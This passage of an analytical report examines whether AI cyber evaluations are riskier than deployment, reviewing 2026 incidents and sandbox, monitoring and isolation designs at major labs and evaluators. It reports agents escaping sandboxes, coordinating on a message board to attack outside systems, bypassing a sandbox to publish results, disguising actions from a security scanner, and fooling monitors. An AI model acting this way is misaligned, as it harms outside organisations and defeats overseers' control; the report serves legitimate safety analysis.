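The evidence about persistence is stronger. To measure maximum capability, OpenAI gave some ExploitGym agents reasoning budgets far beyond those in its products, and the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and end up on the message board. Task difficulty also mattered. The 198 tasks that no model has ever solved make up 22% of the benchmark's 898 tasks, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Anthropic thinks cyber evaluations are unusually likely to produce this behaviour because they favour agents that probe their surroundings and work around obstacles. But developers want persistence in their products too, so the premise describes where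 models are heading in general. Evaluations also involve many runs, but a popular product has far more sessions.

Anthropic says that safety testing comes before a model's release "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of". Whoever builds the sandbox has only earlier models to go by. This was a problem at OpenAI, where agents found flaws that nobody had known about. At Irregular, though, the models' skill was hardly surprising. They got in through weak passwords and other basic weaknesses, and Irregular says most frontier models would have found the real company's site easy to exploit. But everyone was surprised that the models went there at all and then carried on. Capability evaluations are not designed to reveal a model's propensities, which can easily remain unknown after its release.

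The premise about monitoring comes from the developers' own admissions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had concentrated its monitoring on the workloads it considered riskiest, which were internal deployment and frontier reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards success). It did not monitor every run that used tools. This ranking was partly self-defeating, because monitoring evaluations less made them riskier.

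This premise is also the easiest to make false. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. But a monitor will still be less useful in a cyber evaluation than in ordinary use, even if it runs all the time. Irregular points out that existing monitoring tools flag most of an agent's legitimate work in a cyber exercise, because that work consists of attacks.

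### Many runs and a small probability

The effect of numbers is easy to calculate if runs do not affect one another. Suppose that each run has a probability p of going badly wrong. One run goes well with probability 1 − p, so all N runs go well with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one bad run is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Irregular's figure of fewer than one incident in 10,000 advanced simulations gives a convenient upper value for p.

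| Runs (N) | Chance of at least one bad run, at p = 1 in 10,000 | Average number of bad runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 100,000 | More than 99.99% | 10 |

At the rate in Anthropic's original count, about one run in 23,500, ten thousand runs carry a 35% chance of at least one incident. Making each run ten times safer lowers that chance almost exactly as much as launching a tenth as many runs.

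The formula is a problem, though, for the claim that evaluation is riskier than deployment. If a deployed session is a hundred times safer than an evaluation run, one session in a million goes badly wrong. A product with a million sessions then has the same 63% chance of an incident as the ten thousand runs, and at ten million sessions an incident is almost certain.

Real runs are not independent, however, partly because they share an environment. Suppose that one test environment in a hundred has an internet connection nobody knows about, and that one run in a hundred goes wrong in such an environment and none in a sealed one. The average is still one bad run in 10,000. But if an evaluator launches all 10,000 runs in a single environment, the chance of any incident is about 1%, compared with 63% if the runs were independent, and when there is an incident, there will be around a hundred bad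 runs. Evaluators whose runs share a flaw should therefore expect long periods without incidents, from which they can learn little about whether the next environment is sealed.

Communication also makes agents less independent, because one agent's discovery raises the odds for all the others. METR found that more than 50 agents joined OpenAI's main message board within a few hours of its first message. If one agent in 10,000 had independently decided to attack Hugging Face, 30,000 agents would have produced about three attackers. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 700 of them attacked.

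The formula can still give the right chance of at least one bad run if agents influence one another only after one of them has misbehaved, because the first agent to misbehave does so without that influence. But it fails to predict how many will follow. It also assumes that each batch starts afresh, which was untrue at both OpenAI and AISI, where later agents used what earlier ones had left behind.

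### Why the British and Anthropic rates don't compare

AISI found unsanctioned behaviour in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. Anthropic's first count was 6 of 141,006, or 0.004%. The two organisations counted different things, so the roughly 1,900-fold difference between these rates does not show that AISI's runs were 1,900 times as dangerous.

AISI's runs all came from one exercise that deliberately allowed internet access, while Anthropic pooled cyber evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, whether or not it tried to. The two also defined a bad run differently. AISI counted any run in which an agent acted outside its permitted scope, such as by leaving attack code on a public server. Anthropic counted runs in which a model gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. The most serious attempts in AISI's runs failed, so its count would probably be much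 lower by Anthropic's standard.

Both numbers are fragile because the incidents are clustered. Anthropic's count might have been two without the coincidence of a company name. The searches also differed in thoroughness. AISI's staff checked all 122 runs using automated scanning and expert reading, while Anthropic had more than a thousand times as many runs to search and missed one incident on its first attempt.

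The models and prompts differed too. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings. Its 8.2% is best read as a reason for concern about one configuration, and Anthropic's 0.004% as a minimum for a wide mix of tests.

### A single run against a single session

The claim about single runs is persuasive for cyber tests with some route to the internet, and OpenAI's later experiments support it. In these tests, the agent is trying to break into something, the classifiers are off, and the evaluator doesn't control any protections for the people the agent might attack by mistake.

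Part of the difference comes from length. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted many hours, and few customers' sessions last that long, so the gap per hour would be smaller. The comparison also depends on the customer. Asking a chatbot for a recipe is far safer than running an evaluation on a cyber range, but connecting an agent to a company's own servers and leaving it alone overnight may not be. If a sandbox is fully sealed, with no shared service that agents can exploit, a run inside it may well be safer than that overnight job.

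### Evaluation against the other phases

Each phase is dangerous for different reasons, which makes a single ranking difficult.

| | Cyber evaluation | Reinforcement learning | Internal deployment | External deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the task | An evaluator | The developer, in bulk | Staff | Anyone, including criminals |
| Customer safeguards | Often off | Often absent | Varied, with internal controls added | On for most users |
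| What the agent can reach by design | Practice targets; sometimes the internet | The task environment; sometimes the web | The developer's code and systems | Whatever the customer connects |
| Particular danger | An attack on the wrong target | Bad habits that later versions keep | Misuse of real access | Deliberate misuse, at scale |

External deployment is the only phase in which people who want to do harm routinely give the instructions. An evaluator asks for a cyberattack in order to score the model. In Anthropic's first three incidents, Claude worked only on the challenge it had been set, and Anthropic saw no sign that it was pursuing a goal of its own. A criminal, by contrast, would choose valuable targets and keep going after the first success. OpenAI expects attackers to build groups of agents like the ones that broke into Hugging Face, and regards this as a credible near-term threat.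 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the task for external deployment as to "protect against misuse and misalignment at scale". Safeguards are meant to stop criminals from misusing the model, but AISI's jailbreaks of Sol show that they can fail.

AISI reports no clear indication of similar agent behaviour outside testing. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, because nobody noticed the attacks by Anthropic's models for months, even with complete transcripts available, and a developer often sees only part of what a customer's agent does.

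Internal deployment has fewer users, but its agents start with access that an agent in an evaluation would have to steal. In April 2026, months before it discovered its incidents, Anthropic made security a company-wide priority, partly because its staff used autonomous agents on a scale that its access and monitoring systems were not built for. It cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, which suggests that it did not consider the risk minor.

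The broadest evidence on internal agents comes from METR's Frontier Risk Report (May 2026). METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them. A "rogue deployment" is a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises the findings, internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

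METR also tested the defences. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they can read a model's written reasoning. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors in the same way.

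According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR's report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including sandbox escapes, invented results and attempts to cover tracks. METR collected them from system cards, private reports by companies, and cheating in its own tests, so some of them are evidence about evaluation rather than internal deployment. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task, or to seem to have finished it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power.

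OpenAI had a similar difficulty with one general-purpose model, which was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a famous conjecture by Paul Erdős. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that when some OpenAI staff used the model under monitoring, it behaved in ways that the pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI then paused access.

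In the most public case, the model found a real improvement while working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but under the contest's rules, results were to be submitted publicly on GitHub. The model followed the contest's rules, spent an hour finding a way past the sandbox and published its result. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and it was credited in six later record entries. Earlier models had given up on the submission when the sandbox blocked them. On another problem, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions, and when a security scanner stopped it, it disguised its actions and openly said it was doing so.

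Before restoring access, OpenAI wrote new tests from these failures and trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs. It also added a monitor that follows each whole session and can pause it, since steps that look acceptable individually can add up to something nobody would approve. In replays of earlier misbehaviour, the new safeguards caught considerably more and missed only cases OpenAI judged low-severity. In one of these, which was more serious than that label suggests, the model logged in to other machines belonging to its user and tried but failed to enter those of other employees. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after limited access resumed.

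OpenAI presents the episode as a lesson about internal deployment, which is partly right, because staff use exposed behaviour that formal tests had missed. But the speedrun was an internal evaluation, so the episode could count as evidence that either internal deployment or evaluation is risky, depending on how one classifies it.

The same sorting problem is more serious for training. OpenAI's agents first left notes for each other during reinforcement learning, on tasks unrelated to hacking. OpenAI's review of the training runs behind its research model found that out-of-bounds probing of infrastructure increased as one run went on. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about equally common overall in one run, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply. Misbehaviour in an evaluation leaves the model unchanged, but reinforcement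 learning can reward misbehaviour and make the next version likelier to repeat it in every later phase.

An experiment at Anthropic supports this. The company deliberately trained a large model on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack simulated outside systems. The same model before that training and several public Claude models misbehaved less. Anthropic suspects that similar flaws in its normal training contributed to its own incidents. In a review that began in April, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as cheating, broken tasks and faulty configuration.

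OpenAI's old ranking put internal deployment and frontier training at the top because these workloads can combine a capable model with tools, sensitive systems and networks. That was defensible, but OpenAI mistakenly treated a cyber evaluation as lacking that combination because the sandbox was supposed to prevent it. There is also some doubt about how far OpenAI acted on the ranking. Its August announcement puts frontier reinforcement learning among the workloads it monitored most, while its technical report, eight days later, says the effort went mainly into internal coding use "rather than research workloads".

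The companies' next steps suggest that neither now regards evaluation as the only weak point. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. After deciding that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, it extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations of pre-release models, but also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

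The claim that evaluation is the riskiest phase therefore remains unproven. For total harm, it is probably false, given the scale of external deployment and the number of people who would misuse a model. The record better fits the narrower claim that, in the summer of 2026, cyber evaluation had the widest gap between how dangerous the work was and how well it was guarded.

### Beyond cyber tests

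Nearly all the evidence that evaluations can hurt outsiders comes from cyber tests. Anthropic widened its search to training and many unrelated tests and found no further incidents of similar severity, which suggests that the worst outcomes depend heavily on giving an agent something to attack.

Most of the argument fails for biology tests that are just sets of questions. The risk of an outbreak depends on who gets the answers or the unfiltered model, and hardly at all on how many times the test is run. If a biology test includes a programming environment and web search, the agent can overstep in the ways seen elsewhere, for instance by hunting for the answer key, but the harm would probably fall on the website that holds the key. One hint of a closer connection is that, in simulations, the model Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat was also willing to give advice on building bioweapons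 to satisfy a grader.

AI research tests are closer to the cyber cases, and the speedrun is direct evidence about them. Nobody asked for anything harmful, but the agent still got past a control and acted in public. The harm was different, in that OpenAI lost control of an unpublished research result but no outsider suffered a break-in. The concerns about persistence, unknown ability and thin monitoring apply fully to these tests. Evaluators can spot some misbehavior more easily, though, because an agent that starts scanning the network when it should be training a small language model stands out at once, whereas in a cyber range scanning may be part of the task.

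## Keeping deployment safeguards on during an evaluation

Taken most literally, "the same controls" means that the evaluator leaves every customer protection on. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that their production safeguards would have caught or blocked much of what went wrong in the summer of 2026, and both have since run tests relevant to that claim. Of the protections they tested, misuse classifiers stop an agent from doing a cyber exercise at all, while a production prompt or an action reviewer should let it do the exercise but keep it within bounds.

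### OpenAI's hundredfold drop

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises out-of-scope infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI compared the short, generic system prompts it uses for research models with the harness and system prompt of Codex, its coding agent. The Codex prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the Codex set-up could reduce the rate to less than 1% of the baseline. OpenAI's public summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes a drop of "over 100x" but names ChatGPT's harness instead of Codex's.

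This number warrants caution because OpenAI does not give the underlying rates, the number of runs or the model it tested. Its wording ("can drop") also suggests a best case more than an average, and it designed the evaluation around misconduct it already knew about. METR and Redwood Research did not check the number, because confirming the claims in OpenAI's report was outside the scope of their investigation.

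Even a true hundredfold drop might not have prevented the breach. About 700 agents joined the attack, so about seven would have remained, and it took only one to find the Hugging Face credentials and share them. But the agents drew one another in, so if very few had misbehaved at the start, the message board might never have become active.

As OpenAI describes it, the comparison was between harnesses and prompts and did not depend on misuse classifiers. An evaluator might therefore be able to switch the classifiers off, keep the production prompt and harness, and still get much of the benefit. Whether this is worth doing depends on how well agents do at ExploitGym under the production set-up, which OpenAI has not reported. If they solve about as many tasks as they do with the bare research prompts, evaluators have little reason to use those prompts. A much lower score would mean that the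 production set-up suppresses legitimate work along with the misconduct.

### Replaying the incidents with safeguards

OpenAI also tested auto-review, a Codex feature in which a second model checks tool calls that need elevated permissions and, before they run, blocks risky ones or asks the user to confirm them. In a set of recorded runs from the incident, auto-review flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. But the agents could post to their message board with the ordinary access they had for installing packages, so auto-review might never have checked the messages that made the attack so large.

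OpenAI's misuse filters would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym itself, since the benchmark requires working attacks. Anthropic's classifiers have the same problem. On 30 July, Anthropic stated that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents. In September it published tests of this claim, running the transcripts through the cyber classifiers of three newer models, Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. All of them triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (word fragments), on the instructions for the exercise. So the July statement was true, but mainly because the classifiers would have prevented the evaluation.

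Anthropic then scored the models' actions without the instructions. Each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript, including many before the model reached the internet, and one flagged turn is enough to end a session.

Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, is closer to what an evaluator needs. It checks each action the agent proposes and denies those that match a rule, and the agent can then try something else. Anthropic believes auto mode would have caught two of the three incidents.

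| Model in the incident | Actions auto mode would have denied | What the model did after a denial, in limited replays |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Often tried similar actions, which auto mode denied again |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Generally left the real target alone and went back to reconnaissance |
| Unreleased research model | 7% | Rarely continued the attack |

Anthropic attributes the 7% to the run looking unusually like a normal capture-the-flag exercise, which auto mode is instructed not to block. The prompts in these incidents did not specify which systems were in scope, so the reviewer had nothing to check the targets against.

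All of these results benefit from hindsight. The companies chose transcripts of runs that had gone badly, so a high catch rate provides little information about how often the safeguards raise false alarms in ordinary runs. Anthropic uses neither its cyber classifiers nor auto mode in cyber evaluations, because both flag too much. A recorded agent also cannot react to being stopped, and Anthropic ran only a limited number of replays in which the agent could. Both products also rely partly on a user. After three denials in a row, auto mode asks the user whether to go ahead, but an evaluator running thousands of attempts overnight may have nobody available to answer.

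### What a safeguarded score leaves out

Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 cyber tasks, and its developer requires strong safeguards for any model that can solve 50. The model refuses 30 of the tasks it could have solved, so it scores 30, and the developer concludes that the model is well below the threshold. A weaker model that refuses nothing and can solve only 30 tasks would get the same score, but anyone who gets past the first model's refusals can use it to solve 60.

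The evaluator could try to correct for this by counting refusals. Suppose the model also refuses 20 of the 40 tasks that were beyond it. The evaluator sees 30 successes, 50 refusals and 20 failures. The number of tasks the model can solve could be anywhere from 30, if it would have failed every task it refused, to 80, if it would have solved them all. In general, a model that solves s tasks and refuses r can solve between s and s + r. The threshold of 50 is between 30 and 80, so the evaluator still cannot classify the model.

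With real filters, the range of possible scores can be too wide to be useful. *ExploitGym* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that GPT-5.5 solved 120 of the 898 tasks (about 13%) with OpenAI's filters off and none with the default filters on. The filters blocked it before its first tool call in 88.2% of cases, and in the rest it got no further than reconnaissance. If the blocked attempts were counted as possible successes, its score could be anywhere from zero to at least 88%.

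A developer could reply that outsiders will only ever use the safeguarded model, which is true as long as the safeguards hold and the developer keeps control of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol are a reason to doubt that the safeguards will hold. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that if the weights leak, attackers are on essentially the same footing as evaluators. A thief can run the model without the developer's classifiers or account bans and train away its refusals.

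Barnett and Thiergart also argue that no evaluation can establish an upper limit on what a model can do. In one cyber benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a class of memory flaws. With a better harness, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. That model is now very old, but more recently, in *ExploitGym*, Claude Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well past the standard two-hour limit. Even a score measured without safeguards is therefore only a minimum, and leaving the safeguards on lowers it further.

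The argument could weaken with time. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing low-refusal models only until better security and resistance to jailbreaks make it significantly harder for adversaries to bypass safeguards. Scores measured with safeguards on would then be a better guide to what an attacker could do.

For now, scores with and without deployment safeguards can differ widely. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of the same Anthropic model, but only Fable 5 has cyber classifiers. When the classifiers detect cyber work, Fable 5 hands the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, while Mythos 5 scores much higher on skills such as exploit development. Someone who tested only Fable 5 would learn what an ordinary customer gets, but could easily conclude that the new generation was no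 better at hacking than the old one.

Independent testers of Fable 5 faced this problem outside cybersecurity too. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes their choice between a "pure" evaluation of the model and a "practical" one that included refusals and handovers. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis recorded handovers on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index. The practical score is better for customers choosing a product, and the pure score for developers deciding how strong the classifiers need to be.

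### Designs in between

Evaluators do not have to choose between full production safeguards and none.

| Design | Effect on the capability score | Protection for outsiders during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Paired runs, with and without safeguards | None in the unsafeguarded runs | None from safeguards in the unsafeguarded runs |
| Classifiers that log but do not block | None | None |
| Blocking only outside the scope | Small, if the scope is clear | Good, if the monitor recognises the boundary |
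| Safety training kept, misuse filters removed | Some refusals remain | Very different from model to model |

**Paired runs**, one with safeguards and one without, measure the safeguards as well as the model. GPT-5.5 solved 120 tasks without safeguards and none with them, but the safeguarded runs used default prompts, so the result applies only to a user who asks plainly. The run without safeguards is still just as dangerous, but an evaluator can sometimes avoid it by doing the safeguarded run first. If the threshold is 50 and a model scores 55 with its safeguards on, the second run isn't needed to show that the model exceeds the threshold. This will rarely help with cyber tests, where the filters push scores towards zero, but it could help with AI research tasks, which the filters barely affect.

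**Logging without blocking** is roughly what Anthropic did when it ran its classifiers over old transcripts. It gives the safeguards team realistic test data for almost no extra work. But when a classifier flags more than 40% of turns, its log is little help in finding the moment when the agent left the exercise.

**Blocking only out-of-scope actions** leaves the agent free to write exploits for its practice target. After its incidents, Anthropic built a classifier to detect when an agent aggressively probes or escapes its test environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic says its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents, but it designed them for that behaviour, and a new kind of out-of-scope behaviour would be a harder test. AISI is also introducing monitoring that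 can flag or block out-of-scope actions. Its boundary was harder to draw than Anthropic's because its agents were allowed on the internet, so a monitor would have had to distinguish downloading a tool from pressuring a stranger.

Keeping the safety training on during an evaluation reduces accuracy relatively little. The access programmes used for ExploitGym remove the filters but leave whatever refusals the model has learned. GPT-5.4 solved 54 tasks and refused 36, so it could solve between 54 and 90, or 6% to 10% of the benchmark. That range is much narrower than with the filters on. Quitting is harder to correct for, because a count of refusals would miss it. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks, fewer than the 15 solved by the older Opus 4.6, and it often stopped early after deciding that a flaw could not be exploited.

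Safety training, though, gave poor protection in 2026. OpenAI ran its models with reduced cyber refusals, but the Claude models in Anthropic's incidents had all their safety training and still attacked real companies. AISI had relied on this training to some extent. It did not tell its agents to avoid misusing the internet or deceiving people, partly because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told.

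The protection from training also varies a lot between models. Anthropic built a simulated capture-the-flag task that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or planting malicious code, in 82% of runs. The figure was 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. These rates are probably too high in absolute terms, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke the models. The spread is still a problem because testers cannot know beforehand which of these models a new one will resemble.

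### When a model suspects a test

An agent may also behave differently if it thinks it is being tested, and the controls it can see may help it recognize a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for signs of this recognition in six models using a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. In every model, the probe could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts, scoring above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models therefore carry some information about whether they are being tested, but this does not prove that they act on it.

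Other recent work suggests that models often don't change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that a reasoning model's behaviour changes little when it states that it is in a test. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reaches a similar view from experiments on 37 open models, and argues that benchmark-based safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. Still, *A Calibrated Instrument* mentions a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

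*EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave well because it thinks it is being tested, or badly because it thinks its actions have no consequences. The cyber incidents look more like the second case. In Anthropic's simulated task, the model treated something as fake in every run with a severely harmful action. Mythos 5 seemed to regard the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people were bots or actors. But the environment was in fact simulated, so these results cannot show what the models would do if they were sure it was real. Mythos 5's stated beliefs are also weak evidence of its reasons, because in the original incident it explained away signs that the environment was real.

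Models can still suspect that they are being evaluated when the production prompt is kept. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models given a deployment system prompt still indicated that they were in an evaluation 15% to 55% of the time, and the rates were similar or higher with an empty system prompt. This makes OpenAI's hundredfold drop harder to interpret. The production set-up told the agents to stay within bounds, but it may also have looked more like ordinary work than a bare research prompt, and OpenAI has not separated the two effects.

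Anthropic's replays of the Opus 4.7 incident tested evidence that the company was real separately from statements that access was prohibited. In the unmodified replays, the model acted against the real company about 69% of the time. When researchers added a domain registration showing that the business had existed for years, the rate was 67%. A banner on the company's system stating that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model read without changing anything. A forceful note in the instructions prohibiting access cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, so more evidence of this made little difference, but it had not been clearly told that the company was off limits.

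A visible prohibition is therefore worth having in a capability evaluation, as long as the agent still tries its hardest at the permitted task. A visible control might also make the agent hold back on the task itself, which would lower the score as a refusal would, but leave no refusal to count. An evaluator can check for this by running some tasks with the control visible and others with it hidden, then comparing the scores. Hidden controls avoid the problem, and a closed network route also works regardless of what the agent believes about its surroundings.

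## Isolation and internet access

Isolating an agent protects people outside the evaluation even if its safety training fails or it thinks its environment is fake. After its own incident, AISI wrote that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". Internet access is the difficult part, because cutting it may also lower the agent's evaluation score.

### What the environment has to separate

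An evaluation environment has to separate the agent from the host machine, the network, other agents and credentials.

The host is the computer that runs the sandbox. AISI's toolkit, released in August 2025, offers three plugins of different strengths. Two run the agent's commands in containers, which usually share the kernel, or core, of the host's operating system. One of these uses Docker Compose and is the easiest to start with. The other uses Kubernetes, which starts and stops containers as demand changes. AISI intends the third plugin for high-risk evaluations. It uses virtual machines, which have their own kernels, so an agent that takes over a virtual machine's kernel still has another barrier between it and the host.

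The harness needs protection too. In AISI's design, it stays outside the sandbox and sends commands in, but it also has to read the output that comes back. AISI acknowledged in 2025 that agents might one day attack the harness through that output. OpenAI's August 2026 requirements address the same weakness and include stronger isolation for model-written code and for any software that an agent could compromise through the output the software processes.

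The network rules determine which outside systems the agent can contact. If the agent's software (the harness) runs outside the sandbox, the sandbox may need no internet connection. If the harness runs inside, it needs a connection to the model, which is usually on other servers. Anthropic's default for cyber evaluations allows the environment to connect only to the model's API, the interface through which programs send requests to the model.

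Agents in separate virtual machines can still communicate if one can write to a place that another can read. AISI's agents did this through GitHub, although none broke out of its virtual machine. Preventing this communication also improves the measurement. A success rate over 100 runs should reflect 100 independent attempts, but if one agent leaves its solution where the others can find it, the other 99 runs may mostly show whether agents can copy it.

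Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that systems accept as proof of identity. An agent that finds a working one can get into a system without having to defeat its security. Anthropic therefore wants the model's API keys kept outside the environment, where a relay can add them to each request. Otherwise, an agent that escaped the environment could take a key with it and call the model without the harness.

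### How one shared service can defeat all four

In June, ExploitGym agents took over OpenAI's package server, which was connected to the internet and reachable from every sandbox.

Even if every sandbox is intact, an agent that controls such a server is acting from a machine outside its sandbox, with an internet connection nobody meant it to have. If the server accepts files, agents can leave messages for each other there. If they all use one login, or the server stores logins for other systems, their credentials are no longer separate either.

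A stronger sandbox does little to contain an agent that has an easier way out. Suppose an agent gets past both a sandbox and a separate firewall once in 10,000 attempts. If the evaluator adds a package server that bypasses both, and the agent has a 1 in 50 chance of taking it over, the agent's overall chance of escaping rises to about 1 in 50. Making the sandbox ten times stronger would barely change that.

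OpenAI's August requirements prohibit this kind of dependence. Compromising one workload or supporting service must not by itself give an agent unauthorised access to the internet or other internal networks. OpenAI also reconfigured its research environment to remove potentially vulnerable shared services, and reduced standing privileges, the access that accounts hold even when they don't need it. Anthropic has also retired shared internal services. Its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, and its internal services must verify each other's identity before they communicate.

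An evaluator can avoid the package server by installing all packages in advance. But as AISI points out, it is hard to predict which tools a model will need. A wrong guess lowers the score for a reason unrelated to the agent's skill.

### OpenAI's offline redesign

OpenAI was still putting its August rule into practice when another failure occurred on 20 September. A misconfigured server let an in-house model get online during a training run, and the company stopped its top training work for 11 days, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the new set-up that followed. The set-up combines offline environments with several layers of isolation, and it covers the internal environments in which OpenAI trains and evaluates its frontier models.

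OpenAI's models in training now browse and search a cached copy of the web. Their requests never reach the real sites, so they cannot fill in a form, post a message or attack a server there. Constantin reports that OpenAI considers current alignment research, monitoring and internet security inadequate for live access and will keep this rule until they improve.

OpenAI's post contrasts these research settings with the ones customers use, partly because a model in development may not have finished its safety training. Customers' agents can often browse the live web, so running evaluations under the same controls as deployment would mean loosening the limits on internet access.

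Constantin writes that the environment cannot yet be fully isolated, because tests need some outside links to run and OpenAI needs some to monitor them. Any of these links could be exploited as the package server was, so the rule against depending on a single barrier still matters in an environment without web access.

OpenAI then had teams of its strongest models attack the new defences. One of these models was GPT-6 Astra Cyber, which it had not yet released. The agents looked for ways to reach the internet, break through the barriers between internal systems and pass messages between tasks that were meant to be separate. The exercise used hundreds of billions of tokens. OpenAI sent fixes for the flaws the agents found to several open-source projects, including Kata Containers, gVisor, Docker's Moby and the Linux kernel, and it added monitoring for hidden signals between tasks.

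Many other organisations, including users of AISI's Docker plugin, build sandboxes from the same software. Evaluators who could not pay for such a search themselves should therefore benefit if they install the fixes.

In its account of how it manages frontier risk, OpenAI says that by November its strongest models were continually testing its containment. It reports that its agents found no easy way out that its monitors would have missed. This claim depends on the monitors working and on what counts as "easy", and it applies only to the models that did the testing. OpenAI expects future models to find flaws it does not know about.

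### What the specifications require

Anthropic has tightened its network rules twice. Its August practices for cyber evaluations, which it set for its partners and also follows itself, allow exceptions to the ban on internet access. When an outside evaluator needs the internet to test a pre-release model, Anthropic and the evaluator work together to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

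On 9 October, Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations, whatever their subject. The same day, it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes misconduct by Claude on real websites, some of which belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone, reached data reserved for people with a token or a paid subscription, and got round limits on the tool it used to fetch web pages. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than its earlier incidents.

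These cases came from internal use as well as evaluations, but Anthropic's announced cut to internet access covers only evaluations. Network rules may therefore now be stricter for its evaluations than for some everyday staff use of the same models.

| Rule | Isolation from the host | Internet access | Testing the isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI toolkit, August 2025 | Containers or virtual machines, according to risk | Chosen for each evaluation | Managers and technical leads agree on protections case by case |
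| AISI after its incident, August 2026 | Configuration suited to the evaluation | Staff must justify it; fine-grained controls planned for cyber ranges | Design assumes that the agent may overstep |
| Anthropic, cyber evaluations, August 2026 | Hardened sandbox | None by default, except to the model's API | Verification before every evaluation; the model tries to escape first |
| Anthropic, all internal evaluations, October 2026 | – | No live internet | – |
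| OpenAI, frontier research, August 2026 | Stronger isolation for untrusted code and software that processes output | One compromise must not open the internet or internal networks | Models to run simulated attacks continuously |
| OpenAI, training and evaluation, October 2026 | Several layers | Offline environments, with a cached web for training | OpenAI's strongest models attack the containment |
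| METR, by August 2025 | AISI's sandbox plugins | – | – |

METR's row is short because knowing that an organisation has adopted a toolkit reveals little about how it uses it. AISI helped METR, the US Centre for AI Standards and Innovation and the evaluator Apollo Research adopt its plugins, but an evaluator can use the same plugin with or without internet access.

The specifications differ in type as well as strictness. AISI's toolkit helps evaluators choose a level of isolation, and a team could follow it and still choose open internet access. Anthropic's practices set a default, and whoever wants an exception must justify it. OpenAI's August rule describes a result that the whole system must achieve. This is harder to check than a setting, but it would cover services that nobody thought to list.

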